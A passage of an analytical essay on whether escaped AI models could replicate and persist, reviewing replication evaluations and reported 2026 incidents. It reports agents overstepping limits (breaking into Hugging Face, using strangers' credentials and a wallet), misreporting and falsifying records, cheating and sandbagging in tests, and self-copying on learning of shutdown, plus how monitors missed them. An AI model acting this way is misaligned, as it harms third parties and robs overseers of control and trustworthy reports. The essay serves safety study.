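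The remaining option is to send other software after the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find copies and remove them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative, and a hunter capable enough to win might itself escape human control. A hunter would have an important advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

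Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning ahead with other countries. He chose an extreme case, so his conclusion is little evidence of how hard it would be to remove a copy that has just rented its first server, when a phone call to the host might be enough.

Someone would first have to realise that a phone call was needed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommends shared criteria for detection, regular exercises and better tracking of computing power. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains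 control of significant resources before anyone notices.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one such exercise, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. The police might face a smaller version of this problem. Investigators looking for a human fraudster could take a long time to consider that there isn't one, and an arrest would not end an operation that a model was running by itself.

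### Survival and influence

A copy could survive for years and still matter very little. Suppose escaped copies together earned $100 million a year and spent it all renting H200s at the November price of $6.53 an hour. They could afford about 1,750 GPUs, enough to run 43 copies of the hypothetical frontier model. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to give up a batch of 50,000 H200s, nearly 29 times as many as the copies could rent. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $100 million a day from December 2026.

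Hijacked household devices would add little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million TV boxes would provide only about as much as forty H100s. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are easier to monitor than scattered machines. He wants governments to keep it concentrated by tracking chips and encouraging small customers to use cloud services instead of buying their own chips.

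Legitimate developers also keep improving their models. The critic in the 2024 discussion argued that escaped agents would have to improve themselves just as quickly, with far less computing power. Agents that fell behind would face increasingly capable defenders, and their work would lose value as customers gained access to better models.

This argument is weaker if the legitimate developers slow down. Governments might want this if AI became obviously dangerous, but an agreement to slow down would not bind escaped agents. The critic expected that countries able to reach such an agreement could also agree to restrict the agents' access to computing power. Another participant answered that this would reduce the risk but not remove it, and guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work.

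Barnett similarly distinguishes spreading from causing harm. He writes that some AI systems might replicate widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm, but that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult. The number of GPUs a system runs on is an imperfect guide to how much harm it could do. Doing more of most kinds of economic work takes more computing power, but a single break-in at a hospital or power company can do a lot of damage with very little. A small population of copies could therefore be dangerous even if it couldn't compete with any AI company, although such an attack would give the authorities a much stronger reason to find the copies.

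## What evaluations of autonomous replication have measured

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI models have the skills to replicate and keep themselves running. No published test covers every step, from copying the weights out to paying for servers month after month. Each test covers some steps and gives the agent what it would have needed to obtain in the others, so the scores depend heavily on what the agent had at the start.

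### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues measured autonomous replication because they thought it would make a model's other abilities much harder to limit. If many copies ran outside anyone's control, they could buy more computing power, write themselves better harnesses or fine-tune themselves, possibly for years.

The researchers wrote 12 tasks. The easiest included finding a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was fine-tuning a small open-weight model to handle longer texts. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, finding the email addresses of two new employees at a company, and installing an open-weight model on a cloud server. The four agents made 48 runs between them and completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed to overcome problems along the way.

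In the simulated phishing task, for example, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, who shared the target student's name, and made an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page. It then tried to sign up with two hosting companies. It gave up on the first because of a security check, and on the second company's site it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page.

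Another agent had to set up its own harness to restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut down the real harness if it had been running on that machine.

The researchers chose tasks they considered easier than autonomous replication. An agent that could replicate should have passed most of them, so failure was good evidence that these agents were far from being able to replicate. Passing the tasks would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could replicate.

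Kinniment and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to the next generation of models. Even within one generation, they had already found that the public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more tasks than a pre-release version.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in 2024 for what it called "self-proliferation", and OpenAI later ran similar tests on its o1 and o3-mini models. According to Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, both companies tested sub-tasks and found that their models could complete only a few of the important ones. The companies mainly blamed the models' limited creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence. Some sub-tasks involved installing an open-weight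 model or another agent rather than copying the model under test.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai objected that the companies had published too little about their harnesses for others to repeat the tests. They released their own harness and gave agents a single continuous task. Each agent had to create a running copy of itself on another device that would keep working even if the original stopped. It had to transfer the weights and harness, install any missing software and start both parts. The researchers mainly used open-weight models because the copy had to include the model itself.

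Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded, and success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Each agent had ten trials, which is too few to rule out the ability in those that never succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some of the other 21 may have had the ability too.

An earlier Fudan study tested two models in ten trials each. One succeeded in five trials and the other in nine. In one failed trial, the agent accidentally ended its own process.

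These results seem to contradict the companies' findings, particularly since o1 and Gemini 1.0 outperformed the Fudan group's models on many public benchmarks. The harness may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The Fudan agents already had access to the target device, a simulated computer on a server the researchers controlled, so they didn't need to earn money, open an account or break in. Their success is good evidence that public models could copy themselves and start the copy by early 2025, but it is little evidence about whether they could have obtained a computer to run on.

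Pan and colleagues also report successes in harder scenarios. Some agents coped with missing software or too little disk space. Others discovered, while working on an unrelated task, that someone planned to shut them down, and they copied themselves without explicit instructions.

### From 5% to 60% in two years

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the longest series of results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 replication tasks. By summer 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60%. The tasks are a subset of AISI's RepliBench and cover all four of its domains. AISI ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results.

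In AISI's tasks, models did best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. Later evidence suggests almost the reverse. Agents that ran real shops and cafés lost money, while Claude Opus 4.6 got a model working on most of the weak servers in Palisade's 2026 tests. AISI's tasks simplify the real actions, which probably helps an agent more with earning money, which depends on other people, than with installing software.

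The average also covers only 11 tasks. Suppose a model always succeeded at seven of them and never at the other four. Its score would be 64%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points if the tasks were a random sample of the skills involved. The rise from 5% to 60% is much larger than that. But a model that succeeded 64% of the time at every task would get the same average score, and it could try again after a failure, whereas the first model would be stuck whenever it needed one of the four skills it lacked.

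AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would spontaneously try to.

AISI's blog listed no newer replication scores as of 25 November 2026, although the institute had published results for newer models on related skills such as hacking and escaping from sandboxes. It may have run newer replication tests without publishing the results. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models. In the test by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's best result rose from 6% with its May 2025 models to 81% with its February 2026 models.

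### Keeping a service running

Persistence has received less attention than copying. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, criticises earlier tests for often omitting persistence and for underplaying limits on computing power and the money to pay for it. In a controlled command-line environment, the eight models tested succeeded on 65% of model-task pairs. The highest result was level 2 on both its replication and persistence scales.

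Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a form of persistence in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026). The researchers told each agent that it was running as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose shared software starts and stops services. The agent's job was to keep its service available while an automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances.

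To succeed, an agent had to create a separate deployment, because the process would also remove any extra instances it started within the existing one. The table shows results for seven of the 21 model variants.

| Model | Started at least one new instance | Moved to a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
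| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 variants never completed the move. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, kept adding instances to the shrinking deployment. In one failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement, but it wrongly treated the old deployment's continued decline as a sign that the replacement had failed, so it created another. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three instances in 80% of its runs. An agent that used far more machines than it needed would cost more to run and be easier to notice.

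The prompt did not mention replication, so the test partly measured whether a model would think of creating a new deployment. An agent that failed might have succeeded if told to create one. But the agent already had permission to start services on the cluster, and the cluster's owner could have deleted the new deployment as easily as the old one. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o, the new deployment could have contained only a harness, since the researchers didn't have the weights.

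The models were also fairly old. The newest came out around the middle of 2025, although the same study tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for other risks. Small differences between models mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of runs normally and 40% with extended thinking, but the difference could easily be chance if each figure comes from ten runs, as seems likely from the round percentages.

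### What success within ten attempts means

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved "pass@10" above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. This means that it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If *p* is its chance of success on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ > 0.5, so *p* > 6.7%

A model could therefore pass a task family while failing more than nine attempts out of ten. If it had to complete four steps in a row, each with a 6.7% chance of success and no second try, it would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. With ten independent tries at each step, its chance of completing all four would be about 6%.

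AISI's later figures are averages over ten attempts, so they aren't comparable with this one. A model that succeeded in 10% of its attempts at every task would average 10%. It would also have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at each task, and would pass every family by the other measure.

Which measure is more useful depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that fails to install some software loses only time, so its best result in ten attempts may matter more than its average. A bank or cloud company that notices a false application may refuse the next one, so the chance of success on the first attempt matters more there.

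Counting a success within ten attempts also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Researchers normally can, because they know what the correct result looks like. An agent working alone has to judge this for itself and might get it wrong, as in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unnecessary second deployment.

### Separate skills and simplified services

Tests of separate skills are cheaper to run than an end-to-end test, can show improvement long before any model completes the whole task, and help to locate the weakest step. But an agent may handle each step well from a clean start and still fail when it has to use the results of its own earlier work. Air and colleagues point out that RepliBench never tested its skills together in a single pipeline.

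The end-to-end tests, however, cover only part of the chain.

| | Making money | Obtaining hardware | Installing a copy | Persisting | Done in one run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Related skills only | No, researchers supplied a cloud account | A different, smaller model | A script to restart the harness | No |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, the agent had access already | Yes | Only in extra scenarios | Yes |
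| AISI, 2025 | Simplified | Simplified | Simplified | Simplified | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No | No, the agent had a cluster | Yes, within the cluster | Against one automatic process | Yes |

Air and colleagues added a break-in to the steps that the Fudan group had tested, but neither group tested making money or renting a machine. Combining their results with AISI's to conclude that models can do every step would repeat the mistake of multiplying scores from separate tests, and these scores also come from different models and harnesses.

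Real services also differ from simplified ones in ways that are hard to reproduce. AISI lists delays, costs and the difficulty of making different systems work together among the reasons its results may not carry over to the real world. A simulated bank can check a document, but it loses no money from its mistakes and has no history of fraud to learn from.

Researchers can use real services for some tasks. Kinniment and colleagues let their agents browse the real internet while a human reviewed risky actions and intercepted the phishing emails. This review is slow and gets harder as agents take more actions. Letting an agent open accounts under a false identity may also be illegal, even for a test.

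Giving agents open internet access with less supervision can harm people who never agreed to take part. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its tests. A more realistic replication test would carry a similar risk, and the model being tested could also copy itself out of the testers' control.

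### Refusals, harnesses and cheating

Researchers have handled refusals in different ways, and the choice can change a result considerably. In the phishing run described above, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Kinniment and colleagues edited out each refusal and let the agent continue. Counting a refusal as a failure would have ended the run early, and excluding runs with refusals, as Air and colleagues did, would have removed it from the results.

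Excluding refusals can also bias a comparison. Air and colleagues described the task to closed models in seven ways, for example as a security test or a competition. If a model refuses mostly under some descriptions, the remaining runs will over-represent the other descriptions. This could matter for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, but hardly matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which accepted the task in 36 of 40 runs.

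Weak harnesses can make a model look less able than it is. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best available harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one, although the gap has since narrowed. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do because it does not always build a harness for the task, often can't fine-tune the models, and does not give them as much computing power as they could use. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changed both how well agents did and how fast the most capable models appeared to be improving.

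Differences in harnesses also complicate comparisons between models. Air and colleagues ran the Qwen models in ready-made coding harnesses, but gave Claude and GPT a simple one with a single tool. Their finding that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 therefore compares the harnesses as well as the models.

Other problems can make scores too high. Kinniment and colleagues improved their browsing tool using some of the tasks, or parts of them, that they later included in the test. This may have helped the agents, but they still completed only the easiest tasks, so it doesn't affect the conclusion that they were far from being able to replicate. Cheating may be a bigger problem with newer models. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. An agent that finds the answer to a test without doing the task may get a high score for a skill it doesn't have, though finding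 the answer can also take considerable skill.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning about sandbagging. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI acknowledges that its monitor could miss sandbagging, which is one reason a success is better evidence of what a model can do than a failure.

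### Replication in the companies' safety policies

These scores once had a clearer role in companies' decisions. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections the company later introduced with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's first framework counted self-replication with minimal human instruction among the critical risks in its "model autonomy" category, according to Pan and colleagues.

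Both companies have since changed this. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a "tracked" category to a "research" category in version 2 of its framework, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

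Anthropic intended the 2024 checkpoint to prompt further tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses research categories for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Both positions are defensible if replication is a warning sign of other dangers rather than the main danger. METR gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats.

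Removing the replication threshold also did not end Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. The company had put them in place in 2025 because of a different risk, that its models might help people make biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic now reports related evidence under other headings. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, puts tests of autonomy in its section on AI research and development, with a separate update on alignment risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from alignment risks from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. This change concerns how models might behave rather than whether they could replicate. Anthropic also reports in that card that the two models had the strongest overall hacking skills of any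 it had released, which is more directly relevant to their ability to replicate.

The website Live in the Future criticises the policy changes, arguing that guardrails came down in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in ability, and cites the increase in success rate from 6% to 81% in Palisade's tests. The timing matches less closely than that. Anthropic's first change and OpenAI's both came before Claude Opus 4, and Palisade published its results only after Anthropic's second. The website also says that in the 81% of runs that succeeded, the agents handed the task of replicating to the new copy, but Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the copy answered requests.

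The more general criticism is stronger, because AISI's scores were rising while both companies loosened their rules. A company that removes a threshold is no longer committed to a particular response when a model reaches it. It may still test for replication and take the results seriously, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to. Kinniment and colleagues' original argument for measuring replication also still applies, since a model that can spread beyond anyone's control is harder to assess for every other risk.

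## What agents have obtained outside test environments

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computers, accounts and websites without permission. A copied-out model would need computing power and accounts, and agents obtained these several times, mostly by using other people's. No published account of these incidents describes an agent obtaining money it could spend or a machine it could keep, or model weights leaving a developer's network.

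### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments.

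The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

They did much of this through other people's accounts. They found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. They also used a stranger's account at another company to store files for about five days, and launched part of the attack from a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. In May, an agent in unrelated research had set up a small web application on Hugging Face's hosting service using somebody else's credentials. These agents got some hosting without signing up or paying for it.

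But none of this hosting ran a large model. The 41 servers process datasets, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had suitable GPUs. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, at OpenAI's expense. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once.

Some of what the agents had gained remained usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys in files that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used the keys to regain administrator access.

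OpenAI describes no transfer of weights, though it does not explicitly rule one out. One agent downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes. A 5-terabyte weights file would be about 6,800 times as large, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an agent could copy a frontier model out. The agents got closer to the weights when they eventually gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company has since moved the main model's weights to restricted storage. It also took time to find every running copy of the model, even on its own premises. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but six days later it found another version still in use.

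Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anybody had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team had already noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found an unauthorised user account and took the affected service offline, but it resumed its hacking tests two days later. The earlier calculation of how much data could leave a network should therefore use the time until somebody understands an alert and acts on it, which can be weeks longer than the time until the first alert.

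METR's investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Fortune (2026) questioned why OpenAI allowed only six days and gave the investigators no access to the internal model that led the attack. METR, however, thinks the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice.

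### Claude's failed attempt to buy a phone number

Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner built all the tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 is the most relevant because the model tried to pay for something. According to Anthropic, it needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, but both attempts failed. It then registered an address without a phone number, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security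 company's database.

A model with strong hacking skills could not buy a phone number, which costs far less than renting a single A100 for a month. The model still finished what it was doing without money because a free alternative existed, but free alternatives to forty rented GPUs are much harder to find.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task.

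Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed the January break-in, which the company found only by going through old records in August, about seven months later. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the delay does not mean that a model was at large for seven months.

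### Fake identities that later agents could reuse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own incident much sooner. Agents in the hacking test described earlier began taking unauthorised action on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor for this test, but on the morning of 28 July a general security monitor flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI ended every run within an hour.

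Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) involved unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent used the fake profiles mentioned earlier to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

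One agent also left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. An account can therefore be useful to agents after the run that created it has ended. However, these accounts were on GitHub, a code-sharing website that anyone can join for free, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could meet a company's requirements for renting five servers.

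Mythos 5 did not solve the hacking challenge in any of these runs. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes this to human vigilance, the platforms' defences and the agents running out of tokens. AISI supplied the tokens, whereas a model on its own would have to keep buying the computing power to produce them.

### A stranger's wallet, a crypto exchange and a mining agent

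OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, left without funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*). *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the agent omitted the spending from its report. Developers use test cryptocurrency to try out their software, and it normally has no market value, so the agent could not have paid a server bill with it. The case is better evidence of how an agent might behave when it runs out of funds than of whether it could pay for hosting.

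Kovacs also describes OpenAI models that had to look up public data but instead broke into the live systems and took non-public records. Outside researchers have found similar attempts. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents' activity back to at least 6 March, more than six months before they published, and linked at least some of it to OpenAI. They counted three attempted hacks, all on providers of public data. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where several of them work, published the report. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by many of the same researchers, described two more attempts. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in that data in which an agent obtained non-public information.

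News coverage of Transluce's September report focused on the cryptocurrency exchange Quidax. Agents repeatedly tried to submit trades there on 19 and 20 September, but the trades failed, according to *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026). The headline of *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) is more dramatic than the evidence about the exchange, where the article suggests only that OpenAI's agents "may have" been responsible. An agent would also need an asset to trade before it could profit, because a trade only swaps one asset for another.

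In an older case, an agent took real computing power while it was being trained. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper published in December by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training the agent, called ROME. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but when it compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the agent was responsible. Without being prompted to do either, ROME had diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection through which someone outside could have controlled the machine. Axios reported the case in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

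The researchers do not report whether ROME received any cryptocurrency, or how long it mined before anyone noticed. ROME already had access to the GPUs, so it did not have to obtain them. Mining would be a poor way for a copy to pay for rented GPUs. If mining on a GPU earned more than the rental price, the owner could mine with it instead of renting it out. Mining makes more sense on hardware that somebody else is paying for, as in ROME's case.

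### What each agent gained

The table applies the same questions to each case. "None reported" means that the published accounts do not describe any.

| Incident | Computing power | Accounts | Money | Lasting hosting | Weights left? | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Control of dozens of servers, for days | Other people's, plus new ones inside OpenAI's systems | None reported | No | None reported | Hugging Face disclosed it within 5 days. OpenAI linked it to its agents after 9 |
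| Claude Mythos 5 | Its package ran on 15 outside systems | Email and PyPI | Tried and failed | None reported | None reported | Anthropic, in a later search of transcripts |
| Three other Claude models | Access to outside systems | The research model broke into third parties' accounts | None reported | None reported | None reported | Anthropic, in later searches. One case took about 7 months |
| AISI's hacking test, July | None reported | Fake identities on GitHub | None reported | None reported | None reported | AISI, after about 3 days |
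| OpenAI model with a stranger's wallet | None reported | Used the stranger's wallet | Test cryptocurrency only | None reported | None reported | OpenAI disclosed it by mid-October |
| Attempted trades on Quidax, September | None reported | None reported | Trades failed | None reported | None reported | Transluce published within 4 days |
| Alibaba's ROME, 2025 | Training GPUs it could already use | None reported | No proceeds reported | None reported | None reported | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, time not given |

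The column for lasting hosting does not count places to store text, which agents have obtained. A group of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, an obscure German programming wiki, as a message board for about six weeks, according to TechSpot. Outside researchers uncovered this in late August and reconstructed around 18,000 posts. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that agents used more than ten other websites in a similar way, and that this did not amount to hacking. A wiki cannot run a model, but it can hold notes, plans and messages for any agent that finds it. Storing a few megabytes of text for weeks is evidently much easier for an agent than keeping control of a server.

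METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concludes that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside AI companies, but that these would probably not survive an investigation. What happened at OpenAI in July broadly fits that conclusion. The agents regained access after the first clean-up, when OpenAI did not yet understand what they were doing, but lost it after 20 July, when OpenAI began shutting down the models themselves.

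The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered and published. An agent that quietly obtained an account and some money would be less likely to appear than one that attacked a well-known company. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI told Reuters its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's own agents, but outsiders were the first to publish several of the smaller cases.

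### Faulty containment or dangerous ability?

Sceptics see these incidents mainly as failures by people. Anthropic's partner left an internet connection open, and AISI deliberately opened one without telling the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI and AISI had also switched off safeguards that customers' versions of the models have. On this view, the agents carried out their assigned tasks in environments that did not stop them from acting improperly.

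Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that talk of rogue agents suits AI companies because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public thinks the agents act by themselves. In a comment on Schneier's blog, Tris Simondsen made a similar argument from an engineering perspective, writing that to assume capable AI will always do things its developers did not intend is to accept "a broken engineering process".

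The data from OpenAI support part of this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. That is 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The attack did not help the agents' scores. They could already work out the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the program made no such check. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Better tasks might have prevented most of the trouble.

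Faulty tests do not explain all of this behaviour, because AISI's agents sometimes took unauthorised action even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it has since moved away from that view. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection.

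The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, although some commentators have suggested this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did, GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had violated its terms, and OpenAI delayed some of its training as a result. According to DHInsights, Meta also disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test.

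The cause of an incident matters much more for preventing the next one than for judging what the agents can do. An agent that breaks into a company because of a badly designed test has still shown that it can break in. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

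This reply to the sceptics is convincing for hacking but much less so for independence, because the developers and AISI paid for the models' computing power, the expensive part of the operation, and kept the models running. The agents never had to do either themselves, but a copied-out model would. The investigators alone used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to OpenAI's hosted models. At the November price, that sum would rent the forty H200s in the frontier-sized example for about two months.

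### What is known about inclination

AISI saw no model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests up to 2025. Those models were older and less capable than the ones in the 2026 incidents, and researchers have sometimes provoked copying in artificial scenarios. But the published accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe any agent that tried to copy its weights or keep itself running after its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents.

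The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the group. According to METR, some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to learn something for the others. A copied-out model would also need to gather resources without knowing exactly how it would use them. These agents did so to cheat on a test, which shows that an agent can start acquiring resources without any wish to survive.

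Several cases also involved concealment. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated scoring, but the agent with the fake identities was deceiving people. Anyone running a copy without permission would have to deceive its host for months, which is much harder than hiding something from a scoring program.

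Training may encourage some of this behaviour even when developers don't set out to teach a model to acquire resources. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as one training run went on, and sometimes received a reward for it. ROME's developers likewise describe its mining as a side effect of training by trial and error.

The same model can also behave very differently in another setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. A copy running outside its developer's control might lack that harness and those instructions, so the reduction may not apply to it. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude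 Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. That would help distinguish an agent that is only trying to finish a task from one that is trying to keep running. The two could behave alike, since an agent with a months-long task would have a reason to stay online until it finished.
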